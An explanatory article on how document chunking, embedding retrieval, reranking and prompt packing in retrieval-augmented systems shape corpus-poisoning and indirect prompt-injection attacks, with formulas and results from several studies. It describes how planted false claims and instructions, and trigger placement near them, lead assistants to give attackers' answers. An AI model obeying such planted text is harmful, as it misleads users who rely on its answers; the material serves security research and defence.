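# Chunking and context-assembly attacks on retrieval-augmented language models

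## How do documents become the text a model reads?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for answering questions with a language model and a document collection. When a user asks a question, software searches the collection and puts the passages that look most relevant in the model's prompt, next to the question. The model can then answer from material that was never in its training data, such as a company's manuals or last week's email, and the owner can update that material without retraining the model. Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Amazon Bedrock all use RAG.

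Before any question arrives, a program cuts each document into pieces called chunks. The system searches these chunks, so the model rarely reads a whole document. A 300-page manual may contribute two paragraphs to an answer, and which two depends on where the cuts fell, how the search scores text and how much room the prompt has. Someone who can add text to the collection can try to exploit all three. Researchers call it corpus poisoning when someone adds or alters documents to make the system give the answers they want.

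Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the pipeline into an offline phase, which chunks and indexes the documents, and an online phase, which runs for every question. An invented example can serve for both. A property company keeps its equipment guides in a RAG system. One guide covers a heat pump and is 2,000 tokens long, and a tenant asks how often to clean the filter. (A token is the unit in which language models measure text. Microsoft puts it at about four characters for common OpenAI models, so the guide runs to roughly 1,500 words.)

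### From file to chunks

The heat pump guide probably starts as a PDF or a web page, so the first step is to extract its text. Google Cloud's *Parse and chunk documents* describes three parsers for Agent Search, Google's document search service. The default parser extracts machine-readable text in blocks and does not recognise headings, tables or lists. The second applies optical character recognition to scanned PDFs, up to the first 500 pages. The third, the layout parser, recognises headings, tables and lists. It can also add a written description of each image, which helps determine whether a search returns the chunk containing it. Administrators can have the layout parser skip parts of a web page, such as menus, footers and cookie banners. The indexed text may therefore differ from what a person notices on the page, with some words added and others missing.

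The documents are then split into chunks. Microsoft gives two reasons for this. The models that index text accept a limited amount at a time (8,191 tokens for one common OpenAI model), and anything past the limit is lost. A page that covers many subtopics is also hard to represent well as a single item, even when it fits.

The crudest splitters cut the text after a fixed number of tokens, wherever that falls. Most splitters try natural boundaries first. *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) examines three popular frameworks for building RAG systems. It describes how the splitter in one of them, LangChain, divides text at line breaks, then divides any piece that is still too long at spaces, and cuts at the size limit as a last resort. The standard splitter in LlamaIndex, another of the three, tries paragraphs, then sentences, then punctuation within sentences, then single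 words, and merges the pieces up to the limit. Google's layout-aware chunking keeps each chunk within one element of the page, such as a list or the text under a heading.

Any of these can still split a passage between two chunks. This is called fragmentation, and it harms legitimate text as much as planted text. If the split separates "clean the filter" from "every three months", neither chunk answers the tenant's question. The usual remedy is overlap, where each chunk repeats the end of the previous one.

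The arithmetic is simple. With chunks of *c* tokens and an overlap of *o*, a new chunk starts every *c* − *o* tokens, and a document of *L* tokens (where *L* is larger than *o*) yields (*L* − *o*) / (*c* − *o*) chunks, rounded up. Take 512-token chunks with a 128-token overlap. A chunk starts every 384 tokens, and the heat pump guide gives 1,872 / 384 = 4.9, so five chunks:

| Chunk | Tokens of the guide it holds |
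|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 |
| 2 | 385–896 |
| 3 | 769–1,280 |
| 4 | 1,153–1,664 |
| 5 | 1,537–2,000 |

The last chunk has only 464 tokens. The four overlaps put 512 of the guide's 2,000 tokens into the index twice. If the sentence about the filter is at tokens 1,200 to 1,230, it appears in both chunk 3 and chunk 4, so two chunks containing it could be retrieved for the tenant's question instead of one.

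Splitters that respect sentence boundaries produce slightly different counts from this one. When Microsoft ran its own splitter over a NASA book about the Earth at night, with chunks of up to 2,000 characters, it got 85 chunks with no overlap and 113 with a 500-character overlap. That is almost exactly the one-third increase the formula predicts (2,000 / 1,500).

### Published chunk settings

Many builders start with the numeric settings in a vendor's documentation. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a paper on attacks against large RAG systems, lists four such settings, and the list matches the vendors' documentation.

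| System | Chunk size | Overlap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Search (Microsoft) | 512 tokens | 128 tokens | Recommended starting point |
| Agent Search (Google) | up to 500 tokens | none listed | Default |
| RAG Engine (Google) | 1,024 tokens | 256 tokens | Default |
| LlamaIndex SentenceSplitter | 1,024 tokens | 200 tokens | Default |

Azure's figures are recommendations that a builder has to enter by hand. Google Cloud allows a chunk-size limit of 100 to 500 tokens for Agent Search, and the default is the maximum, 500. The entry for RAG Engine matches Google Cloud's *Fine-tune RAG transformations*.

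LlamaIndex's documentation is inconsistent about the splitter's default overlap. The splitter's reference page gives 200 tokens, while a tuning guide, *Basic Strategies*, gives 20. The reference page is more reliable for this splitter because it also shows the source code, though another splitter in the same library does default to 20. With a strict token count, the heat pump guide becomes three chunks with an overlap of 200 and two with an overlap of 20.

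Chunk sizes are also easy to misread because some splitters count characters rather than tokens. De Stefano and colleagues used 1,000-character chunks with a 200-character overlap as their experimental default, which is only about 250 tokens per chunk.

### Indexing and retrieval

The system now has five chunks of the heat pump guide and perhaps many thousands from other documents. It needs a way to score each one against a question the user has not asked yet.

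One way to match a question to chunks is to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Chen and colleagues' default embedding model produces 768 numbers per text. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of an arrow's tip, with the arrow starting at the origin. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. With only two numbers per text, a question at (4, 3) and a chunk at (3, 4) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, a close match. A chunk at (−3, 4) gives 0, no match. Embeddings can match texts that use different words, so a chunk about "washing the air screen" can score well for a question about cleaning a filter.

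An embedding is a list of numbers that has the same length however much text goes into it. Google Cloud warns that smaller chunks give more precise embeddings, while larger ones can miss details. If one sentence in a long chunk answers the tenant's question and the rest is about wiring, the text about wiring moves the chunk's embedding away from the question's. This is called dilution, and it affects planted passages in the same way.

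The older way is keyword matching, most often with a formula named BM25. It adds up a score for every word the question and the chunk share. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the formula corrects for chunk length because longer chunks contain more words. BM25 works well for part numbers and names but doesn't match synonyms. Hybrid search combines both kinds of score, for instance as a weighted sum.

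When the tenant's question arrives, the retriever converts it into the same form as the chunks and returns the *k* best matches, called the "top *k*". The value of *k* is often small. LlamaIndex defaults to 2, and Chen and colleagues used 5 in their main experiments.

In a large collection, the retriever usually compares the question with only some of the items. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a collection of 500,000 documents, comparing a question with every item took 70.5 milliseconds, while searching a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) index took 0.7 milliseconds. HNSW links each item to some of its near neighbours, and a search follows these links toward the question, scoring only the items it passes. Azure AI Search, Elasticsearch and several other products use HNSW. A search can miss a good match, including planted text, if the links it follows don't lead there.

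Some systems then add a reranker. The system computes each chunk's embedding before anyone asks a question, so the embedding cannot take the question into account. A reranker processes the question and one chunk together and scores the pair, which is slower and usually more accurate. Running it on the whole collection would take far too long, so it scores only a shortlist. In the setup LlamaIndex recommends, the retriever returns ten chunks and the reranker keeps three. Irrelevant text that scored well on embedding similarity may drop out here, but it has to outscore only the other chunks on the shortlist to stay in.

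### From chunks to prompt

Context assembly is the process of selecting, ordering, trimming and placing chunks in the prompt. Packing is the part that fits the selected chunks into a limited number of tokens. In the simplest case, the software just pastes the chunks above the question, as it might with five 512-token chunks, which take up at most 2,560 tokens. The tenant's prompt might contain chunks 3 and 4 of the heat pump guide, which share 128 tokens of text, and three chunks from other guides.

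De Stefano and colleagues found four patterns in LangChain's documentation for passing retrieved chunks to a model. The first pastes all the chunks into one prompt. In the second, the model drafts an answer from one chunk and revises it with each further chunk. In the third, it answers from each chunk separately, and another call merges the answers. In the fourth, it also answers from each chunk separately but scores each answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score. These patterns expose a system in different ways. One bad chunk is enough to decide the outcome in the fourth, while in the first the model reads that chunk alongside others that may contradict it.

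Context assembly is part of a broader practice called context engineering, which Anthropic's 2025 article *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the strategies for "curating and maintaining the optimal set of tokens (information) during LLM inference" (the running of a trained large language model). The article contrasts this with prompt engineering, the writing of good instructions, which a developer does once and then refines. Context engineering is repeated at every step because an agent (a model that uses tools in a loop) keeps producing and fetching new material, and something has to select what goes into the next call. The retrieved chunks share the space with system instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation so far.

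This selection is still necessary with larger context windows. Anthropic points to tests in which models recall facts from their context less reliably as the context gets longer, and advises developers to look for the smallest set of useful tokens. Following that advice keeps places in the prompt scarce. If planted chunks take three of five places, only two remain for legitimate ones. Palanisamy and colleagues describe context construction and evidence packing as critical but underexplored points of attack, and specifically mention ordering, truncation and the displacement of good evidence.

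### What the attacker can and cannot do

The usual attacker in this literature can add a document to the collection but cannot change the models, the retrieval software or the user's question. Adding a document is easy when the collection takes in public web pages, forum posts or incoming email. De Stefano and colleagues assume an attacker who can guess roughly what a user will ask, though not the wording, and who does not know which language model or embedding model the system runs. Chen and colleagues' attacker knows only the topic of the questions, but also knows that the system uses an HNSW index and can test the attack on a publicly available retriever.

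Such an attacker usually does not know the chunk settings either, but it is unclear how much protection this gives. The four published settings above span only a factor of two in size, and an attacker can prepare for all of them.

Planted text can be a false claim or an instruction. A false claim is meant to be taken as evidence, for example that the heat pump's filter never needs cleaning. It works only if the model treats it as credible, possibly over honest chunks in the same prompt. PoisonedRAG, the best-known early attack, uses false claims. A planted instruction tells the model to do something, such as ignore the other passages or recommend a certain firm, and works only if the model treats data as a command. This is called indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives in a document and not from the user.

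Indirect prompt injection and false claims are easy to confuse in practice. De Stefano and colleagues write about indirect prompt injection, but their opening example is a false claim. An attacker sends a Gmail user an email that contains no command and says that one of the user's contacts has a new address. When the user asks Google's Gemini assistant for that contact's address, it gives the attacker's.

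Neither kind of text can do anything until it is in the prompt, and the usual measures reflect this. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. Chen and colleagues write it as a product:

ASR = retrieval success rate × conditional ASR

The retrieval success rate is the share of questions for which at least one planted document ranks in the top *k*. The conditional attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those questions for which the attack succeeds. With 40 planted documents in a collection of two million, the attack reached the prompt for 72.5% of questions and succeeded in 40.7% of those cases, giving an ASR of 29.5% across all questions.

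Splitting an attacker's passage into chunks can make it less likely to be retrieved, or less likely to change the answer once it is. The chunk with the false claim may rank too low to be retrieved if the text that makes it relevant to the query ends up in another chunk. A chunk with only the relevant text may be retrieved, and counted as a success, without affecting the answer. Retrieval rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is.

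ASR figures from different papers should also be compared with care, because the criteria for what counts as the attacker's answer vary. Chen and colleagues used a keyword matcher and checked it against OpenAI's GPT-4o on 4,000 responses. The ASR was 35.8% according to the matcher and 33.6% according to GPT-4o, so small differences between papers may come from the scoring. Answers that give both the correct and the false version are a bigger problem, since one researcher can count them as successes and another as failures.

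## What does splitting a document do to a planted passage?

Fragmentation, dilution and overlap affect planted passages and genuine evidence alike, because a splitter divides text by length, line breaks and sometimes topic, which don't indicate whether a sentence is true.

### Fragmentation

An attacker usually writes without knowing where the document will be split. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Confundo* that this can go wrong when a chunk boundary lands in the middle of the planted text or the chunk size differs from what the attacker expected. They add that researchers tested earlier attacks on documents too short to split. A planted document of 100 tokens fits into one chunk under the published settings of Azure, Google and LlamaIndex. Fragmentation matters for longer documents and for passages that an attacker inserts into a page someone else wrote.

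How often it happens is a matter of counting. Suppose a passage of *L* tokens starts at a random position in a long document, and the splitter makes chunks of *C* tokens with an overlap of *O*. The passage lies whole in a given chunk if it starts on the chunk's first token, or its second, and so on until the last token of the passage is also the last token of the chunk. That makes *C* − *L* + 1 good starting positions for each chunk. A new chunk starts every *C* − *O* tokens, so the chance that the passage lies whole in at least one chunk is

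P(whole) = min(1, (*C* − *L* + 1) / (*C* − *O*))

The formula holds only for passages no longer than a chunk, because a longer passage never fits in one. The minimum is needed because the fraction exceeds 1 when chunks overlap enough that, at some positions, the passage fits entirely inside two consecutive chunks.

With 128-token chunks and no overlap, a 40-token passage stays whole at 89 of every 128 starting positions (70%), and a 100-token passage at 29 of 128 (23%). Azure recommends 512-token chunks with a 128-token overlap, so a new chunk starts every 384 tokens. With those settings, a 100-token passage is always whole in at least one chunk, and a 200-token passage is whole at 313 of every 384 starting positions (82%). In general, a passage is always whole in at least one chunk if it is at most one token longer than the overlap.

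| Chunk size and overlap | 40-token passage | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128, none | 70% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| 500, none (Agent Search) | 92% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 512, 128 (Azure) | 100% | 100% | 82% | 55% |
| 1,024, 200 (LlamaIndex) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 1,024, 256 (RAG Engine) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

These figures are based on a plain sliding window for every splitter, which is least accurate for Agent Search because its layout-aware chunks follow the page's structure. They are also based on a random position for the passage. A passage at the top of the document stays whole if it fits in a chunk, because the first chunk starts at the document's first token. Legitimate documents that open with their main point have the same advantage.

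*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) measured how often splitting loses honest answers. It used chunks without overlap and 500 questions from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. At 80 tokens per chunk, 23 of the 500 answers no longer appeared in any chunk. The number fell to 14 at 100 tokens, 9 at 120 and 3 at 140. Part of this loss comes from a filter that deleted very short chunks (about 20 tokens or fewer), which are mostly the leftover ends of paragraphs. SQuAD answers are often only a word or two, so a chunk boundary rarely falls inside one, but it is more likely to fall inside a planted paragraph, which is much longer.

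A cut can also change a passage's meaning while leaving both halves readable. *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) uses the term "segmentation boundary fault" for answers that depend on where the cuts fall, such as when a disclaimer is separated from its clause. Suppose one sentence in the heat pump guide explains how to run the pump without its filter, and the next restricts this to factory testing. If a cut separates them, the system can give a tenant dangerous advice even without an attacker.

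### Dilution

A passage that stays whole still has to be found. A toy model shows how much the rest of the chunk can matter. Assume that the embedding of a chunk is the weighted average of two arrows of length 1, one for the planted text and one for everything else, with weights equal to their shares of the tokens. Let the planted text have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the question and the rest 0.2, and let the two have a similarity of 0.2 to each other. If *w* is the planted share, the similarity between the chunk and the question is

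(0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*)) / √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)² + 0.4*w*(1 − *w*))

The top line averages the two similarities. The bottom line is the length of the averaged arrow, which is less than 1 because the two arrows point in different directions.

Forty planted tokens in a 128-token chunk give a planted share of *w* = 0.31 and a similarity of 0.42 / 0.81 = 0.52. In a 512-token chunk, the same forty tokens give *w* = 0.08 and a similarity of 0.25 / 0.94 = 0.27, only 0.07 above the 0.20 that a chunk with no planted text would score. Because the planted text affects similarity only through its share of the chunk in this model, an attacker would need 160 planted tokens to get back to 0.52 in the larger chunk.

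Real embedding models are not simple averages, since they process all the words of a chunk together. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, checked how far the averaging picture holds. They first proved an exact result for pure averages. Take *k* sentences, each with an arrow of length 1, and let *D* be their average distance from one another, where distance means 1 minus cosine similarity. The average similarity between a sentence and the text as a whole is then

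√(1 − *D*(*k* − 1)/*k*)

The more varied a text is, the worse its embedding represents any one sentence in it. Suppose the embedding is the average of the normalized embeddings of ten sentences. If the sentences have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other, their average similarity to the text's embedding is 0.91. If they have an average similarity of 0.2 to each other, it is 0.53.

They then tested a real embedding model, bge-large, on groups of ten sentences from research abstracts. The sentences in each group were consecutive, further apart or picked at random, and the model embedded each group as one text. The embeddings of more varied groups again tended to be further from those of their own sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match in order).

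A retrieval test in the same paper found that mixing topics changed search results much more than length alone did. When Gao and colleagues lengthened every sentence by repeating it up to ten times, a search still found the same nearest neighbour almost every time. When they instead joined each sentence to the ones that followed it, or to random ones, the nearest neighbour stayed the same in only about 70% of cases, and in fewer as the texts grew.

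So dilution is mainly a problem for an attacker who adds a sentence or two to a page about something else. An attacker who writes the whole document can keep it on one subject. In the toy model, if the rest of a 512-token chunk has a similarity of 0.7 to both the question and the forty planted tokens, the chunk's similarity to the question is 0.73 instead of 0.27.

Position also matters, unlike in a plain average, because embedding models tend to favour text near the beginning. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models on questions whose answers lay at the beginning, middle or end of documents, and each model came to favour the position it was trained on. Training on an even mix reduced the sensitivity to position by 56–87%. Common training data puts key information early, as news articles do, which would explain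 the usual preference for the beginning. With an ordinary embedding model, a planted sentence probably affects a chunk's embedding more when the chunk happens to start with it.

### Duplication through overlap

With 512-token chunks and a 128-token overlap, a 40-token passage fits entirely inside the overlap at 128 − 40 + 1 = 89 of every 384 starting positions. The whole passage therefore appears in two chunks at 23% of positions and in one chunk at the rest. If both copies rank in the top five, the passage takes up two of the five retrieved chunks.

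Agaram Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Self-Conditioned Positional HNSW for Overlap-Aware Retrieval in Chunked-Document RAG Systems*, describe how overlapping chunks cause a practical problem even with honest documents. A similarity search ignores the fact that chunks 3 and 4 of a document share text, so it often returns both and wastes room in the prompt. They propose a minimum gap, which skips any candidate chunk too close in the document to one already accepted. With a gap of 2, accepting chunk 3 rules out chunk 4 but not chunk 5. They ran no controlled comparison to test whether this improves retrieval. The gap also offers limited protection against an attacker, because it does not filter out copies of a passage placed in separate documents.

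The benefit of overlap for honest evidence is less clear. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (2026) reports no measurable benefit and recommends leaving overlap out. The extra chunks that overlap created were mostly near-duplicates. The tested pipeline kept sentences whole and used a sparse retriever, which scores texts by weighted terms rather than dense embeddings.

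*Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a different result for embedding-based retrieval from Indian government regulations. A 32-token overlap beat both no overlap and a 64-token overlap at every chunk size tried. With 256-token chunks, recall of the right evidence in the top five chunks was about 0.90 with the 32-token overlap and 0.87 with none. The two pipelines differ enough that both results can be right.

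By the containment formula, that 32-token overlap would raise the chance of a 100-token planted passage staying whole from 61% to 70%. Adding overlap to keep legitimate answers whole protects planted text in the same way.

Chen and colleagues tested their attack with and without splitting, using Azure's recommended settings and the Llama 3.1-8B model. Splitting did not weaken the attack. The retrieval success rate rose by 0.30 to 1.13 percentage points and the attack success rate by 0.02 to 0.36 points, both negligible increases. Chen and colleagues suggest that the overlap kept the false claim together with its supporting text, and that longer documents produced several chunks, each of which could be retrieved. The first explanation fits the formula, according to which any stretch of up to 129 tokens always stays in one piece at these settings.

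### Small chunks against large ones

Fragmentation and dilution pull in opposite directions. The next table combines the containment formula with the toy model for a 40-token passage.

| Chunk size | Whole, no overlap | Whole, overlap of a quarter | Similarity to the question if whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 39% | 52% | 0.81 |
| 128 | 70% | 93% | 0.52 |
| 256 | 85% | 100% | 0.35 |
| 512 | 92% | 100% | 0.27 |
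| 1,024 | 96% | 100% | 0.23 |

Small chunks are more likely to split a planted passage, but a chunk that holds the whole passage has little other text to dilute it. Large chunks almost always hold the whole passage along with enough other text to make the chunk less similar to the query. Overlap between chunks makes the passage more likely to stay whole without lowering that similarity. Chunks of 128 tokens with a 32-token overlap work well for retrieving a short passage surrounded by unrelated text, whether the passage is honest or planted.

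Splitting instead weakens an attack whose match to the question is spread across a long document. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this by dividing the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's similarity. A document that fits into one chunk scores 1. In the toy model the ratio would be above 1, since cutting away unrelated text improves the match. For three older attacks, Nie and colleagues found median ratios of 0.30 to 0.34 at a chunk size of 128, and the medians were almost 0.4 higher at 512. The attacks did badly with small chunks because no single chunk carried enough of the match. Attackers can train planted text to withstand unknown chunk boundaries, but these three attacks did not do so.

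Builders choose a chunk size to improve answers, and the best size varies with the material. In *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (2025), the top-ranked result on TechQA, a set of technical support questions with long answers, was correct for 4.8% of questions with 64-token chunks and 71.5% with 1,024-token chunks. Some of that rise is expected because a larger chunk covers more of the document. On SQuAD, which has short answers, the figure was 64.1% with 64-token chunks and rose only slightly with larger ones.

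*A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) found a similar divide among medical questions. Exam-style and fact-heavy queries did best with 128-token chunks, while scientific queries kept improving as chunks grew to 2,048 tokens. Chunk size made almost no difference when all queries were pooled.

Small chunks suit a system that answers short factual questions, but they also leave a short, planted false claim undiluted. Using larger chunks as a defence dilutes the claim more, but the system then handles genuine short facts less well.

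### Where the cuts fall, and who decides

The containment formula describes fixed-size splitting, which ignores content. A document's author can influence where the cuts fall in a passage only by changing how much text comes before it, and has to know the splitter's settings to do this on purpose.

Separator-based splitting gives the document's author much of that control. LangChain's splitter tries blank lines before single line breaks, to keep paragraphs together where possible. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler version that cuts at every line break. With either method, a paragraph shorter than the limit will normally stay in one piece wherever it appears, and the percentages for random cuts no longer apply. This helps anyone who keeps each instruction in its own paragraph, whether a technical writer or an attacker. Splitters that merge short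 pieces up to the limit, as LlamaIndex's does, still put a short paragraph in the same chunk as its neighbours, so dilution remains.

Headings can affect more chunks than paragraph breaks do. Microsoft offers a layout tool that captures a document's headings and chunks the body by paragraphs and sentences. Google Cloud has an option, off by default, that adds the headings above a passage to chunks from the middle of a document. This helps with honest text, since a chunk that contains only "every three months" becomes findable once "Cleaning the filter" is added above it. But a planted heading is also copied into every chunk beneath it, so it avoids fragmentation and can make chunks of unrelated text look relevant.

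An attacker who uploads a whole document controls its title, headings and line breaks, while one who can only post a comment controls the line breaks in the comment but usually not the page's title or headings. A parser that discards the layout removes this control, but it also makes splits more likely to cut through legitimate passages.

Semantic splitting tries to cut a document where the topic changes. It embeds each sentence, compares neighbours and cuts where the similarity is unusually low. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) uses a fixed threshold of 0.75, while Zhou and colleagues set the threshold by a percentile. The effect on planted text should depend on whether that text needs its surroundings to be retrieved. A false claim about filters in the middle of a page about wiring would tend to get its own chunk, undiluted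 by the text about wiring. An off-topic instruction that relies on the surrounding text to get retrieved would tend to be separated from it. These are inferences from how the method works, and the comparisons of splitting methods don't test them because they include no planted text.

Comparisons of chunking methods give builders little reason to use semantic splitting. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on two document collections with three embedding models. Semantic splitting rarely beat plain token windows or windows adjusted to sentence ends. In one test on a million documents, recall among the top 100 results was 57% with token windows and 48% with semantic splitting. Late chunking, which embeds the text before cutting it, was often weaker too. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that simple structural methods worked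 better than splitting by a language model for searching a collection, although splitting by a language model worked better for finding a passage within a single book.

Caspari and colleagues recommend token windows as the default for most large systems, and adding the document's title to each chunk as a low-overhead improvement. Token windows give the document's author little control over where the text is cut, but adding the title puts the author's words in every chunk.

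### An early measurement: Neural Exec

Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, were among the first to measure whether planted instructions survive splitting. They used an optimisation program to find strings that make a language model carry out an instruction found in a document. Handwritten strings usually contained line breaks to separate the instruction from the surrounding text. This was a weakness because most splitters cut at line breaks first, so Pasquini and colleagues designed their strings to fit on a single line.

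For each run, they drew a question from SQuAD 2.0 and inserted the instruction at a random place in the accompanying paragraph. They mixed it with other SQuAD paragraphs, split the text with LangChain's recursive splitter, embedded the chunks with a popular open model (all-mpnet-base-v2) and retrieved the best matches for the question. A run counted as a success only if one retrieved chunk contained both the whole instruction and the string meant to trigger it. They did 500 runs for each string and setting.

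At 500 characters per chunk, which Pasquini and colleagues describe as the usual default, about 80% of the optimised instructions persisted. Handwritten ones did worse, mainly because of their line breaks. They point out that persistence fell with smaller chunks because the splitter cut the instruction more often, and because a chunk that held the whole instruction had less room for the relevant text that got it retrieved. An instruction, unlike a false claim, usually has little to do with the question, so it dilutes the relevant text. Strings optimised to disturb the embedding of that text as little as possible had a clear advantage at small chunk sizes.

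An instruction counted as a success only if it survived splitting and was then retrieved, so splitting broke at most about 20% of the instructions. The 500-character chunks held roughly 125 tokens each, a quarter of the size Azure recommends, and larger chunks would have broken fewer instructions. Retrieval was easier than in practice because the planted text competed with a few other paragraphs instead of a large collection. The 80% is the share of instructions that would have reached the prompt. The simulation stopped before any model read the chunks, so it didn't measure how many of those instructions a model would have followed.

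## Do attacks built for whole documents survive a full pipeline?

Researchers tested most published attacks on RAG systems in a simplified setting, where the system indexes each planted document whole and passes the best matches straight to the model. Four later studies tracked attacks through pipelines that split documents first, through to the final answer. The attacks' loss of effectiveness ranged from nearly total to none.

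Two of the older attacks, PoisonedRAG and Joint-GCG, target specific questions that the attacker knows in advance. In PoisonedRAG, a language model writes a passage supporting a false answer, and the attacker adds the target question or its keywords to raise the passage's rank. In Joint-GCG, an optimisation program adjusts the passage's wording using gradients (calculations of how a small change to the input would change a model's output) so that the passage both ranks high and steers the answer.

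### A plateau near 40%

De Stefano and colleagues built their test from 119 questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches that Wikipedia pages answer. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a document containing a false answer. The collection also included a page with the correct answer to each question and 3,000 unrelated pages. The default system, which had no reranker, split these documents into 1,000-character chunks, retrieved six and gave them to Llama 3-8B.

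Before the attack, the system answered 75% of the questions correctly. With one plain planted document per question, it gave only the false answer to 19.3% of the questions and both the false and correct answers to another 18.5%. On average, 1.9 of the six retrieved chunks came from the planted document, which means many planted documents were long enough for the splitter to divide.

They then tried four published methods for raising a document's rank. Each adds a short piece of text, called a trigger, to the planted document. The simplest trigger is a copy of the target question. The other three methods use gradients or a language model to find wording that ranking models score highly.

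Averaged over the methods, the system gave the false answer to 27% of questions when the trigger came immediately before the false claim. When the trigger came at the start of the document, the figure was 18%, and the attack worked no better than with no trigger. When the trigger was a copy of the question, moving it next to the claim raised the number of false answers from 28 to 46 out of 119.

The splitter is the likely reason. Suppose a planted page opens with the tenant's question about the heat pump's filter, and the false claim that the filter never needs cleaning comes 300 words later. A 1,000-character chunk holds roughly 190 words, so the question and the claim end up in different chunks. The first chunk ranks high but contains nothing false, and the chunk with the false claim lacks the trigger question that would raise its rank.

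Even in the better position, only the copied question (39%) and one other method (37%) came close to a 40% success rate. A third method reached 24%, and the fourth did no better than a plain document. De Stefano and colleagues conclude that most attacks succeed about 40% of the time across configurations, or up to 60% if answers that give both versions count as successes.

Changing the system's settings helped little. Attack success changed only slightly as the chunk size went from 400 to 1,800 characters. De Stefano and colleagues also combined the settings that had looked best individually, including twelve retrieved chunks, a stronger embedding model and GPT-4. Against a plain planted document, correct answers rose from 43% to 69%, but false answers did not fall (19% before, 21% after). The gain came from questions where the system had previously mixed the correct and false answers or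 given neither.

Extra honest documents helped more against the attack. In a smaller test with 20 questions, six planted documents per question produced the false answer about 60% of the time when the collection held one honest page on the subject, and about 45% when it held four. These figures are rough because each question accounts for five percentage points. In the same test, adding more planted documents also helped the attacker, and two plain ones did about as well as one optimised document.

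The attacks succeeded 40% of the time in a realistic pipeline. The experiment did not include a run with unsplit documents, so it does not show whether splitting lowered the success rate, raised it or left it unchanged.

### Steep losses with small chunks

Nie and colleagues did run that comparison. In their simplified pipeline, the retriever returned whole documents. In the full one, the system split documents into chunks, and a reranker filtered the chunks that the retriever found. They tested PoisonedRAG, Joint-GCG and a third published attack, the RAG Paradox. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, the success rates were:

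| Attack | Whole documents, retriever only | Chunking, retriever and reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 13% |
| RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |

The drop was similar on two other datasets and with five other models. Across these combinations, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 12–17% of questions in the full pipeline and Joint-GCG on 27–37%.

The starting figures use a somewhat lenient measure of success. For PoisonedRAG in the simplified pipeline, 88% of GPT-4o's answers counted as successes for the attacker, but 33% contained the correct answer. If both figures cover the same questions, at least 21% of the answers must have contained both the correct answer and the attacker's. De Stefano and colleagues would have classed those as ambiguous. By that stricter standard, PoisonedRAG's starting success rate was 67% or lower, still far above 13%.

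Nie and colleagues attribute the collapse to attackers optimising the whole document while the system scores chunks. They measure this mismatch with the ratio from the previous section, which they call the Signal Retention Rate (SRR). It is the best chunk's similarity to the question divided by the whole document's. For 100 documents aimed at Natural Questions and split into 128-character chunks, the median SRR was 0.319 for PoisonedRAG, 0.297 for Joint-GCG and 0.343 for the RAG Paradox. In their tests, rerankers reliably kept a chunk only if its SRR was about 0.70 or more, and at this chunk size every document from the three older attacks fell below that level. With 512-character chunks, the medians were around 0.7.

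Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile with the explanation. PoisonedRAG retained slightly more of its signal than Joint-GCG did, yet its success rate in the full pipeline was less than half as high. The low value for PoisonedRAG is also odd because its documents contain the target question. Most questions in the dataset are well under 128 characters, so at least one chunk should hold most or all of the question and match it closely.

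The chunk size behind the main results also matters, but Nie and colleagues don't state it. Their other results suggest it was 512 characters. Their new attack, designed to survive chunking, scored 92% in the main comparison for Natural Questions and GPT-4o. In a separate test of chunk sizes with the same questions and model, it scored 80–85% at 128 characters, 85–88% at 256 and 89–94% at 512 when the system embedded each chunk separately.

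If the main results do come from 512-character chunks, fragmentation explains only part of the large drop in the success rate. At that size, about half of the PoisonedRAG documents had a chunk above the 0.70 threshold, so the reranker should have let many of them through, but the success rate was only 13%. Either the reranker removed more chunks than the threshold suggests, or the chunks that got through often lacked the false claim. SRR can't be used to test the second explanation because it measures only similarity to the question.

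Four months earlier, Hu and colleagues had reported a similar weakness. In their setup, the attacker hides a short passage inside a longer, harmless-looking document. The system splits the document into 128-token chunks and gives the best three to the model. They tested four older attacks, including PoisonedRAG and Joint-GCG. On questions about the Harry Potter books with Llama 3-8B, the most successful attack, AuthChain, had a 54% success rate. They contrast such results with the much higher rates that earlier papers reported for short documents, although other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap.

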